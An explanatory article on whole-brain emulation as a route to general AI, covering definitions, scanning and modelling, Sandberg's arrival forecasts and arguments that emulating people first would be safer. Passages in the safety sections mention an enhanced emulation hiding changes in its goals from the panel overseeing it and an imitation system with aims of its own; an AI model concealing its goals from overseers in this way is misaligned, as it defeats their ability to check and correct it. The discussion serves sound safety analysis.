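# Whole-brain emulation as a route to general AI, and the brain as a design for AI agents

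## What brain emulation is, and the other ways of building from the brain

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for scanning a brain in fine detail and then running a computer model that behaves as the original did, for the same internal reasons. In science fiction, the idea is called "uploading". The standard technical account, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford and describes what such a model would have to reproduce and which technologies it would need. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Neuroscientists have built basic models of the brains of a worm, a larval fish and a fruit fly, but Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, lists the components he thinks any emulation must have and finds that no existing model has all of them.

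*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Many scientists want a brain they can experiment on under full control, and clinicians want a way to test treatments quickly. Others hope for AI systems with an architecture like the human brain's, because they think such systems might be easier to align with human values.

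### The parts a model has to represent

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and sends out its own when they add up to enough. This signal, called a spike, is an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels down the cell's output fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, the junctions through which one neuron acts on the next. Some synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to spike and others make it less likely, and they differ in strength. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, a fruit fly about 140,000 and the roundworm *C. elegans* about 300.

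A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Researchers make one from dead tissue by fixing the brain chemically, cutting it into very thin slices, photographing the slices under an electron microscope and tracing each cell from one slice to the next. The finished map shows the connections but reveals much less about how each neuron responds to its inputs, because electron microscopy captures few of the molecules that response depends on. Emulation therefore also needs a functional model, meaning the equations and parameter values that describe how neurons and synapses respond and change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats scanning and functional modeling as separate problems, and compares scanning a brain to learning the weights of an artificial neural network. An emulation needs the scan to supply the wiring of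 a particular brain and the functional model to run it.

Plasticity and neuromodulation make the task harder still. Plasticity is change in the strength or existence of synapses, and learning depends on it. A model without plasticity, called a frozen emulation, might react to events and use what its wiring already stores, but it could not form lasting memories. Neuromodulation is chemical signalling, by dopamine for example, that changes how whole groups of neurons respond. The same wiring can therefore behave differently from one hour to the next, so a map of the wiring is not enough to predict what the animal will do.

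### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator runs old software by reproducing the low-level functions of the machine it was written for. In their usage, a simulation only has to get the outward results right. Their formal version describes a system by its state x(t), a rule f that turns the current state and the inputs I into the next state (x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))), and an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance, from nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f when each state of one system is paired with exactly one state of the other.

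Read strictly, this standard would rule out emulating brains. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original diverge, and Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that the brain contains chaotic dynamics. They therefore suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model then follows a course that the original could also have followed.

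Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model trained on everything one person wrote in a diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it, so many different internal processes could produce the same text. This thought experiment suggests that good imitation within the range of the training data is weak evidence of emulation, and that a better test is how the system behaves in situations the data doesn't cover.

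Both definitions also depend on a chosen level of detail. An emulator of an old computer reproduces its bits and ignores the exact currents in its circuits, which works because the logic does not depend on small variations in current. Sandberg and Bostrom call this independence scale separation, and they leave open whether and where it occurs in the brain. They list eleven levels of detail for modeling a brain, from high-level information-processing modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll in 2007, the workshop's small group of participants mostly chose levels four to six. Level four represents spiking neurons, level five adds ion channels and the currents through them, and level six adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Nobody has settled the matter since. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe expert views as disparate,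 with some experts open to the possibility that a faithful model must represent individual molecules.

### What counts as a minimal brain emulation

To decide when a model deserves the name at all, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) set out criteria for a "minimal brain emulation", which their website *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives in one sentence. The model must:

- cover approximately all the neurons;
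- take its connections from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single spot that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold;
- run at the timescale of spikes.

The website and the report's full text define "whole brain" differently. The full text, dated September 2025, sets the threshold at 90% of the biological brain's neurons, while the website sets it at 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A human brain emulation that only just met the website's threshold would leave out about 4.3 billion neurons, roughly the total in 60 mouse brains.

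The list contains neither plasticity nor neuromodulation, so a frozen emulation could pass. The bar is deliberately low, and Zanichelli and colleagues stress that meeting it doesn't show whether a model is accurate, which depends on how well its predictions match a real brain. Schons uses a stricter standard in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, which he calls biologically faithful emulation. It adds the growth and pruning of connections, interacting systems of neuromodulators, neurons modelled in several compartments and a virtual body. An emulation would need to come close to this second standard to do a person's job, because without plasticity it could not form lasting memories of its work.

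### The three steps of the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning, translation and simulation.

Scanning begins with preserving the brain and cutting it into pieces a microscope can image, while keeping track of how fibres continue from one piece to the next. The thinnest fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, and the workshop's consensus was that the whole brain would need to be imaged at a resolution of roughly 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

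Translation turns the images into a functional model. Software first corrects distortions, fills in lost data and traces the cells. It must then identify synapses and cell types, estimate the parameters of each, and store the results in a database of the brain's components. Combining this database with equations for how the components behave produces a program that a computer can run.

The last step is to run the model of the brain, which Sandberg and Bostrom call simulation, although the result is meant to be an emulation as they define the term. This requires enough memory and processing power. It also requires a simulated body and perhaps a simulated environment, because a brain receives input from the senses and sends output to muscles. They assume that simulating only some parts of the body will be enough.

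Zanichelli and colleagues divide the field differently, into three capabilities: recording the activity of living brains, mapping brain structure, and emulation with embodiment. One of the milestones in 2008 was to show that all the relevant functional properties of neural tissue could be deduced from a scan. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues called inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge. They consider recordings indispensable, both for setting a model's parameters and for checking its behaviour.

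### How close to the brain

Emulation is the most literal way of building from a brain. The alternatives take less from it, and they fall roughly on a scale.

| Closeness | What the builders take from the brain | What the result should share with it |
|---|---|---|
| One individual | The wiring and cell properties of a particular brain | That individual's memories, skills and ways of responding |
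| A species | Wiring and cell properties typical of the species | The species' range of behaviour and capacity to learn, but no particular animal's memories |
| An architecture | Selected parts or mechanisms, and the way they connect | The functions of the parts copied |
| Loose inspiration | A single principle or two | Little beyond that principle |

The top two rows correspond to success criteria in the roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom require an individual emulation's activity to resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's. The owner of an emulated pet should be able to recognise it. An individual emulation of a human is an emulated person. Sandberg and Bostrom list being conscious and being the same person as the original as further criteria, but mostly set them aside.

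An architecture taken from the brain is the least clearly defined of the four. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use the term neuromorphic AI for a system that draws on the human brain in part but not entirely, and they equate it with "a partial brain emulation". Sandberg and Bostrom use "partial brain emulation" more narrowly, for an emulation of a subsystem or a small volume of brain, such as a retina. Here, a partial brain emulation is a working model of some parts or mechanisms of a brain, or the knowledge needed to build one, and neuromorphic AI is what an engineer might make with it. The engineer would be using the brain as a reference design, an existing system that serves as a specification without being copied in every detail. Barrett and Baum warn that a system built by such selective borrowing might have human patterns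 of cognition but lack human motivations. "Brain-structured model" is the broad term for any AI system whose parts and connections someone has deliberately patterned on a brain, whether from a connectome or from a textbook diagram of its regions.

The scale measures resemblance, not ability, so a faithful emulation of one fruit fly would be in the top row even though it could not hold a conversation.

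De novo AI, which people design and train without copying a brain, lies outside the scale. Today's language models belong in this category, even though they are built from "neural networks". In his guide, Schons puts them at the lowest level in a table of biological accuracy and calls them successful simulations of the brain, but in his essay he denies that they are brain simulators and compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. The essay's view is more accurate. A language model may match much of what people write, but its developers train it to predict text and never check its inner workings against a brain.

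Barrett and Baum define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with approximately human-level or greater intelligence in all respects. Agentic AI is AI that pursues goals over many steps by planning, remembering and acting.

### Where the positions part

People who agree on these definitions still have different goals. Some see emulation as a second route to AGI that depends more on better instruments and less on a theory of intelligence. Others add that if machines of human ability are coming anyway, it would be safer for the first ones to be copies of people, whose motives are at least familiar. A more modest proposal is to use the brain's architecture as a design for agents without copying any individual. Some researchers would also use brain-structured models as safety testbeds, to try out a method or hypothesis before anyone relies on it elsewhere. One worry about much of this work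 is that it will stop partway, producing enough knowledge of the brain to speed up AI but no emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the range where stopping would be harmful at anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems solved.

Some of this disagreement is about values and strategy, but much of it is about facts. How much of an animal's behaviour follows from its wiring diagram? Can anyone scan a whole human brain at the required resolution, then turn the scan into something that works and keeps learning? If so, would it happen before de novo AI made the choice moot, and at a price somebody would pay?

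## The case for emulation as a second route to general intelligence

The case for emulation starts from the fact that generally intelligent systems already exist, in the form of human brains. Instead of inventing such a system, engineers would copy one. As a set of numbered premises, the argument runs:

1. Human brains are generally intelligent.
2. Whatever makes them so is physical, and a computer could in principle calculate it.
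3. A model can capture it at some level of detail coarser than individual molecules.
4. Therefore a good enough copy of a human brain would be generally intelligent, even if nobody understood intelligence.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defends a shorter version of the argument in *The Singularity*. He claims that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that the emulation would be AI, by which he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. He allows that disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention could stop this from happening.

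The brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but not that anyone can copy a brain. In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) makes a similar argument from evolution. Because evolution produced human minds, he takes it as proof that a simple algorithm can generate general intelligence, although it used an unfathomable amount of computation. Evolution has worked at least once, but emulation has no such precedent, because nobody has yet copied a brain of any size and had it work like the original.

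### Which premises are empirical

Human brains are generally intelligent almost by definition, since people usually define general intelligence by comparison with humans. Some philosophers object that a brain alone is not enough, because the mind also includes the body, or even a phone. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, considers this a small obstacle. Anyone able to copy a whole brain could also give it simulated senses, muscles and things to interact with.

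The second premise is that the brain is physical and that a computer could calculate what it does. Biology strongly supports the claim that the brain is physical. As Chalmers puts it, every organ, including the brain, appears to be a system of parts that interact according to laws. The claim about computation is more contested. In 1961, J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems to argue that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and Hubert Dreyfus denied that it works by applying rules to symbols.

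Chalmers replies that engineers could still build an artificial system that used the same quantum processes, or the same non-symbolic ones. This reply works against Dreyfus, because an ordinary computer can simulate a network of neurons without giving it any symbolic rules of thought. It works less well against Penrose. If Penrose is right, someone might build an artificial brain out of exotic hardware, but nobody could run a brain as a program on an ordinary computer, which is what emulation usually means. Few arguments about emulation depend on this possibility, but it is how the second premise could turn out to be false.

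John Searle and Ned Block raise a different doubt, that a perfect emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. That is reasonable when asking how to reach AGI, though it would not reassure someone who hoped to survive as an upload.

The third premise is entirely empirical, and it decides whether emulation is practical. Chalmers does without it by arguing that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, so it could emulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. This shows that emulation is possible in principle, but not how much computation it would need, which could be prohibitive. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimates that simulating the brain's proteins would take roughly 10²⁷ million instructions per second, and Sandberg thinks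 emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than that. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see "no fundamental reason" why a simulation could not include enough biophysical detail to behave just like a particular person's brain. But that is also a claim about what is possible in principle, and nobody has shown how much detail is enough.

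If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows, provided that "good enough" includes the brain's capacity to learn, which a frozen emulation lacks.

### Technology against insight

Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that emulation "relies less on theoretical insight and more on technological capability" (quoted in Barrett and Baum). Designing an intelligent system from scratch may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet, and there is no way to measure how far off those ideas are. Emulation depends on microscopes, computers and laboratory measurements, whose speed and cost people can track from year to year. Sandberg and Bostrom made the same contrast in 2008, writing that AI, unlike emulation, had no "clear metric" of how far away success was.

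The contrast was more persuasive at the time than it is now. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the main bottleneck for AI was finding the right algorithms, and that no one had come close. If progress in AI depended on a conceptual breakthrough of unknown difficulty, emulation looked attractive as a large but well-defined engineering project.

Bostrom was confident that emulation would not succeed within about fifteen years, because several of the technologies it needs did not yet exist. He thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that somebody would have the right insight for AI in the near future and write the program on an ordinary computer. Emulation may be easier to forecast than AI, but he did not conclude that it would come sooner.

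### What a copier has to know

One objection is that copying a brain also takes understanding, because a brain has far more physical detail than any model can include, and whoever copies it must know what to leave out. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who advocates emulation, makes this point in *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He says the people involved in the 2007 workshop largely agree that their report, despite its title, was not a roadmap. It dealt almost exclusively with acquiring structural data and did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out the rules of an unknown system by comparing its inputs with its outputs. Koene thinks nobody can settle how much detail an emulation needs without solving that problem.

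Emulation is hard partly because each neuron has its own arrangement of ion channels, the molecules responsible for its electrical signals. In principle, every neuron therefore behaves differently, and measuring one would reveal nothing about the next. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* identifies neuron types as one possible way around this problem. If neurons of the same type behave nearly alike, researchers can measure a few and apply the results to the rest, but a wiring map can't show whether they are alike enough for this to work.

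In a passage that Mandelbaum quotes, Sandberg says that people building an emulation need to understand the brain's parts and how they interact, but not the brain as a whole. The argument for emulation is that a builder could use a functional model of a synapse without being able to explain how a person proves a theorem. Linssen and Koene propose functional tests for choosing the level of detail, which offer a practical way to proceed without a theory of intelligence. A team could leave out a molecular process, check whether the model still performs as the brain does, and put the process back if it doesn't.

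Mandelbaum is still sceptical, because the properties a copy must preserve depend on its purpose. He finds it plausible that a belief is defined by its function: perception causes it, and it combines with desires to produce action. He finds it much less plausible that the experience of seeing green is defined this way. If consciousness depends on the brain's biology, a copy of the brain's wiring might not be conscious. This is a serious objection to emulation as a path to immortality, but a weaker one to emulation as a path to AGI, which requires only competence. Mandelbaum accepts that emulation could produce AI without preserving anyone's identity.

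The reply therefore shows that copying a brain would take more than engineering. Builders could do without a theory of intelligence, but they would still need a great deal of knowledge about cells. The Conversation's *Why you'll never be able to upload your brain to the cloud* dismisses talk of uploading as meaningless without a "major epistemological breakthrough" in understanding the brain. That goes too far, since experiments on cells and comparisons with small animal brains could supply much of the knowledge without any single breakthrough, though they could take a very long time.

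### How independent the route is

Emulation also looks attractive because it could succeed even if machine learning stalled. Better scanners and measurements of neurons do not depend on anyone discovering a better learning algorithm. Researchers can also track progress in emulation independently of progress in language models, by checking whether a model of a worm, a fly or a mouse behaves like the animal.

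The two routes are only partly independent. *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a brain has far too many synapses for people to process by hand, and predicts that neural networks will help turn the images into three-dimensional maps. Progress in machine learning would therefore speed up emulation. Both routes also need cheap computing, so both would suffer if chips stopped improving. Emulation is most useful as a backup if AI researchers have all the computing they could use but run out of ideas.

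### Sandberg's estimate of 2064

If emulation is mostly a matter of technology, it should be possible to forecast. Sandberg tried this in 2014 with a Monte Carlo model, which draws random values for each uncertain quantity, works out the result and repeats the process many times. He set four conditions:

- enough computing power to simulate a brain at the necessary resolution;
- a project with the money to buy it;
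- a scanner that can capture at least one human brain at that resolution;
- enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model.

Sandberg's program ran 100,000 scenarios. For each one, it randomly chose the emulation's level of detail, with the choices centred on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, and a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars. It also projected the future price of computing in each scenario by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random resampling of historical data. It counted the hardware as ready in the first year the budget could buy enough computing.

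Sandberg had no comparable data for scanning and neuroscience. He assumed that serious work would begin at a random point in the next thirty years. For scanning he added about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten, by analogy with the mapping of the human genome. For neuroscience he used a standard deviation of thirty years. In his model, emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready.

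Among Sandberg's scenarios in which emulation arrived at all, it arrived before 2064 in half and before 2040 in only 2.4%. Mandelbaum reports the estimate as a 50% chance of emulation by 2064, omitting the condition that emulation arrives at all. In 20% of Sandberg's scenarios computing never became cheap enough, so the model's overall chance by 2064 is only about 40%. That figure also assumes that a scan can be turned into a working model, because Sandberg saw no way to estimate the probability that it can't.

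The result depends heavily on the assumed price of computing. Sandberg reran the model with an older dataset and with a pure exponential curve, which has no lower limit on cost:

| Assumption about computing | Middle half of arrival dates | Median | Scenarios where hardware never suffices | Most often last to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, main dataset | 2053–2080 | 2064 | 20% | Hardware (56%) |
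| S-shaped curve, older dataset | 2047–2074 | 2059 | 51% | Neuroscience (51%) |
| Pure exponential curve | 2101–2129 | 2115 | None, given enough time | Hardware |

Changing the curve moves the median by half a century, and changing the dataset changes which technology is the bottleneck. In *Computing cost floor soon*, the economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of the paper, which had the 2059 median, for assuming that the price of computing would soon reach a floor. He found it wildly implausible that artificial computing would stay more expensive than brain tissue forever, or that research budgets would never grow. However, removing the floor does not bring the date forward in Sandberg's version, because his exponential curve follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster improvement after 2000, so the hardware arrives later.

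Which prerequisite arrives last also affects how much warning people would get. If hardware comes last, emulations of smaller animals will already be running, so people can see what is coming. If neuroscience comes last, Sandberg thinks success could be sudden, perhaps after the public has given up on the field. Neuroscience came last in 35% of his main scenarios, which weakens the claim that emulation has a clear measure of progress.

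Sandberg described the inputs as his own guesses and advised readers to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt". His main price data came from a 2006 paper, and he wanted to replace them with newer figures. The 2064 median is best read as what one well-informed researcher's assumptions implied in 2014.

### Whether copying would be fastest

Clune thinks copying the brain is unlikely to be the first route to general AI. He calls this the "mimic path" and distinguishes it from the manual path, in which researchers design the pieces of an intelligent system and fit them together, and from his own proposal for algorithms that generate AI. His main objection is that the mimic path gives up the efficiencies of abstraction. If an ordinary artificial network could do everything that a column of neurons in the cortex does, an AI engineer would use the network, while someone committed to copying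 would still simulate the column in computationally demanding detail. Clune adds that researchers lack good tools for observing what happens inside a working brain, and that people on this path often want to understand human intelligence as much as to build AI.

The argument about abstraction is strong if somebody can find the right abstraction. If nobody can, simulating the wasted detail lets researchers proceed without understanding what it does. So the choice between the two routes depends on whether computing power or ideas are scarcer.

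Hanson expected ideas to be the scarcer of the two. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which emulations, or "ems", are the first machines to match human workers. When he asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come toward human-level ability in twenty years, they typically answered 5–10% of the way. At that pace, reaching human level would take centuries. He thought emulation could arrive within about a century.

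Most of the book is about the economy that would follow. Once one em can do a job, an employer can make as many copies of it as there is hardware to run them. The supply of workers then grows as fast as factories can make computers, wages fall towards the cost of running an em, and the economy might double every month or so. A comment under *Computing cost floor soon*, apparently by Hanson, adds that filling an em economy would not require scanning large numbers of people, because most ems would be copies of other ems. The commenter expects the first scans to destroy the brain, but thinks there would still be enough of them.

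Sandberg's model suggests that such an economy might not begin as soon as emulation works. If hardware is the last technology to arrive, a million dollars buys at most one emulation running at human speed, and sometimes only a thousandth of one. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, hardware has had time to get cheaper, so the same money could run many copies from the start.

Expert opinion was already split before Hanson's book appeared. Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Among participants at AGI conferences, 46% included whole-brain emulation in their answers, but none of the respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors did.

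Hanson's extrapolation has held up poorly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing trends now fall in the 2030s. The large expert survey they cite has a later median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Both dates are well before 2064, Sandberg's median for emulation, so even if his estimate is right, emulation would probably arrive second.

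## The case that copying a person first would be safer

Some people want emulation to come first even if it is the slower route, because nobody yet knows how to make sure that a powerful AI built from scratch has goals people would approve of. An accurate copy of a person would already care about what the original cares about, so no programmer would have to specify its goals.

Human values would be very hard to write down. Bostrom shows that even one of the simplest moral theories, on which only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, leaves a lot undecided. A programmer would still have to decide how to weigh intensity against duration, and whether two identical copies of a happy brain contain twice the happiness. A wrong answer in a powerful system could be disastrous. Copying a brain avoids the need to answer these questions, just as it avoids the need for a theory of intelligence, because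 the copy would have the same views as the person, even if those views are confused.

Copying a person first would be safer only if the copy is accurate enough to preserve the person's values and other people can live with those values. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book on LessWrong, notes that preserving values might require a more accurate emulation than doing a job would. Small modelling errors could alter a personality, so an early emulation might write good software but care less about other people than the original did. *3. Uploading*, part of a LessWrong series on AI and ethics, points out that uploads would not be aligned with humanity or even with each other, because humans aren't.

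Defenders of copying a person first usually argue that human selfishness and cruelty fall within a range that people have long experience of handling, while an AI's goals could fall far outside it. Bostrom grants that an emulation would be more likely to have human-like motives than, say, to care only about calculating digits of pi, but he says that how reassuring this is depends on one's view of human nature.

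### Salamon and Shulman's argument

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman and published by MIRI, Salamon builds a strategy on the point about values. She first argues that AGI of any kind would change the world quickly. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a digital mind or run it faster on faster machines. Copies of a single mind should coordinate more easily than different people do. An AI that does research as well as its makers can also work on improving itself. Salamon thinks most ways of changing the world on that scale would kill everyone, and she compares designing a powerful AI that leaves people alive to threading a needle.

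Emulations are also digital, so they could do most of these things, but they have the advantage of being "a relatively known quantity". They have human values, for better or worse, and Salamon illustrated the bad side of those values with a picture of marching soldiers.

She does not expect a world of emulations to last. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so the period must end in either AGI or a permanent halt to research. Emulations could also change themselves. Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, software so tangled that changing one part disturbs the others. But people could still try variations and copy any that worked. Competition might also erode values if employers learned to engineer job skills separately from the rest of a personality.

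She thinks today's world isn't stable either. She names four stable outcomes: totalitarianism, human extinction, an intelligence explosion that people control, and one that they don't. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence as AI systems improve themselves. Emulation is worth pursuing if going through an emulation stage first makes a good outcome more likely.

Salamon thinks copying a person first would probably be safer, largely because it could allow more time for safety work. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before any other country. If the first developer of emulation had a similar lead and could run its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, the emulations would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design safety measures before a rival caught up. Without such a lead, an arms race rewards whoever gives up safety for speed.

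The 4,000 years depend on plentiful hardware, a condition Salamon states explicitly. If hardware were scarce, as in Sandberg's scenarios where it arrives last, the lead could shrink back to four years. Physical experiments also wouldn't run any faster, so one that takes an hour would seem to take six weeks to an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a person. The extra millennia would therefore help most with problems that people can solve by thinking alone.

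Salamon counts a version of this delay as an advantage. She cites a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Emulations would speed up along with their hardware, so from their point of view computers would stop getting faster, and they could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. She adds that people could design safety rules and institutions for emulations before the technology existed, because emulations would resemble humans. Emulated researchers might also take a longer view because they could be immortal.

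She is least sure that anyone could make emulation come first. Progress in the hardware, imaging and neuroscience it needs would also speed up brain-like AI. She expects neuroscience to be the bottleneck, so more funding there might help. Another possibility is for a partly controlled AGI to develop emulation, and for the emulations to then build a more sophisticated AGI. She concludes that the strategy is at least worth investigating.

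### What the copies would do

The simplest plan is to copy people who are already good at making AI safe. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* lists emulation as one possible way to enhance human labour for this work. In Bostrom's extreme example, a team with a six-month lead runs its emulations at 100,000 times human speed and gets 50,000 years of work from them. With enough hardware, the emulations could also copy themselves and work on different parts of a problem in parallel.

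A team could also test an emulated person in ways no employer can test an employee, by starting the same saved emulation repeatedly in different situations. The team could then give it a narrow role that it had shown it could perform reliably. Salamon thinks organisations built this way could be more predictable than the individuals in them. She illustrates the idea with the panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching, and accepts that moral objections might rule it out.

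A more ambitious plan is to gradually make emulated people superintelligent. Bostrom describes how a group of emulations might try this. A few members adopt a change while the rest study its effects. If the rest find that the change has not corrupted anyone, they adopt it too. If it has, the affected members get no further enhancements and lose their say in key decisions. Because each step is small, the unmodified members are never much less capable than the members they evaluate.

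The weak point is that the panel can test its methods only on the kinds of mind that already exist, but must then use them on minds slightly beyond that range. An enhanced member might also hide a change in its goals while the panel is watching. Bostrom suggests small steps, long trials and continuing review by a group of unmodified originals. These take time, which a team racing against competitors may not have.

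### davidad's proposal

David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, has a plan for producing the fast researchers. He called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might achieve human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discusses it with Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and the host in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 LessWrong dialogue. The host sees running safety researchers faster as a third option, besides slowing AI down and making the researchers more productive. He compares the plan to Superalignment, OpenAI's proposal for an automated alignment scientist, and suggests that a copied human might come with a better guarantee of good values than a language model.

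Davidad plans to measure the brain's proteins as well as map its wiring. He argues that thought is too fast for chemicals to travel far, so all signalling outside the tiny gaps at synapses must be electrical. Voltage differences exist only across cell membranes, so building an emulation requires knowing what the membranes and synapses do. Their behaviour depends on how much they contain of each of many proteins. He would therefore swell preserved brain tissue to eleven times its size in each direction, attach coloured tags to the proteins and photograph them through light microscopes.

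To learn how to turn such scans into working models, his team would use brain organoids, which are small, lab-grown clumps of human neurons. The team could record a living organoid's activity, then slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recording.

The cost comes mainly from the number of microscopes. A human central nervous system of 1,400 cubic centimetres would swell to about 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second, so finishing in ten years would take around 600,000 of them. At $200,000 each, that comes to $120 billion before research and running costs. X-rays from a particle accelerator might cut the cost of imaging equipment to $3 billion, but they can distinguish very few protein tags. The X-ray method would work only if the proteins in cells and synapses can be inferred from their shapes, and nobody yet knows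 whether they can.

The participants spent less time on whether the result would be safe. One distinguished a human-like emulation from a "humanish" one, which would look and behave much like a person but work differently inside. He expected that copying the brain's structure would make the human-like kind more likely, and he thought that experimenters could check whether the emulation reacted for the same causal reasons as a biological brain.

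As a shortcut, the host also proposed training a large neural network to predict brain activity the way language models predict text. Thiergart worried that such a system might match a person's inputs and outputs yet behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Another participant agreed, arguing that a scan lets researchers calculate what a brain will do from its physical causes, while a trained network has to extrapolate from examples. If that is right, the better safety guarantee requires emulating the person in the strict sense, not just simulating them convincingly.

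The dialogue ends with a list of questions the participants did not reach. One is whether the uploads would resemble the patient H.M., who could not form new memories after brain surgery. A frozen emulation would have this problem, so davidad's researchers would need plasticity to make progress on anything hard.

### Learning a person without a scan

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a post on LessWrong, extends the idea of inherited values with a thought experiment in which you scan your own brain and run a faster copy. The author would not exploit such a copy and expects that it would not scheme against the original. If so, a more capable agent can share the goals of a less capable one. The author suspects that such copying is essentially the only way this can happen.

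This suspicion combines two claims. The first is that emulation is enough for alignment. The author is confident of the weak form of this claim, that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. The strong form is that an emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, which the author thinks is roughly true of some people but not all.

The second claim is that emulation is necessary. The weak form is that building a smarter agent aligned with someone is very difficult in practice unless the agent is built, openly or not, around an emulation of that person. The strong form is that a perfectly aligned successor must be an emulation. The author calls this a very strong claim but finds it reasonably plausible.

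Even if emulation is sufficient in this sense, an emulation that cares about its original need not care about anyone else. The author accepts this, rejects the idea of shared "human values", and aims only to align each AI with one person. The result would be a world of competing emulations, which the author would like to live in. That world would be safe for everybody only if the emulations, or their originals, could keep the peace.

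The claim of necessity is harder to defend. Parents care about their children, and friends care about each other, without being copies. The author replies that parents partly shape their children's values to match their own, and that close friends have detailed mental models of each other. But parents care about a newborn before they have much of a model of it. The author knows of no airtight mathematical argument either way.

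The practical proposal is to build an emulation gradually by imitation. A learning system would observe one person and use recordings from the person's brain to predict what that person will do next. At first the recordings would be so recent that the system could almost read the decision directly from them. Trainers would then supply older and older recordings, so that the system had to learn how the person decides. The proposal requires training the system from scratch, because one built on a large existing model might begin with abilities far beyond the person's.

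Yudkowsky objects to imitation in general by comparing the imitator to an alien actress, who must be more intelligent than a person to predict them well and may have aims of her own. She needs the extra intelligence because running a model of someone once produces only one thing they might do, while a predictor needs the probabilities of everything they might do, which can take a great many runs. The author accepts the argument but replies that this difference in computation disappears if behaviour is predictable enough. With good brain recordings, predicting a decision might take no more computation than simulating it, and training would then be less likely to produce an actress.

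That is an untested hope about how training will turn out. Until someone checks the system's inner workings against the brain, it is a simulation of the person, with the same weakness as Zanichelli and colleagues' model trained on a diary. The author recognises this problem and calls for a better theory of how such systems generalise. A note at the top of the post describes an even bigger obstacle: the system must learn to predict only the person, not the world around them, which would require a very carefully constructed environment.

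The author also expects these emulations to be less efficient than ordinary AI, by a margin that grows as systems get larger. The plan therefore works best if people can pause the more dangerous kinds of AI while the emulations do their research.

### Whether a copied person would stay trustworthy

An emulated person would wake up as software, among copies of themselves and with a chance at enormous power. The scan might have destroyed their original body. Nobody has been in that position, and Bostrom doubts that anyone can predict how even a virtuous person would behave in it, especially after major enhancements. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* acknowledges that running someone 10,000 times faster than everything around them could drive them insane. It also predicts that an emulation would drift away from its original over time, even without mistreatment. At 1,000 times human speed,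 it would live through 83 years in a calendar month.

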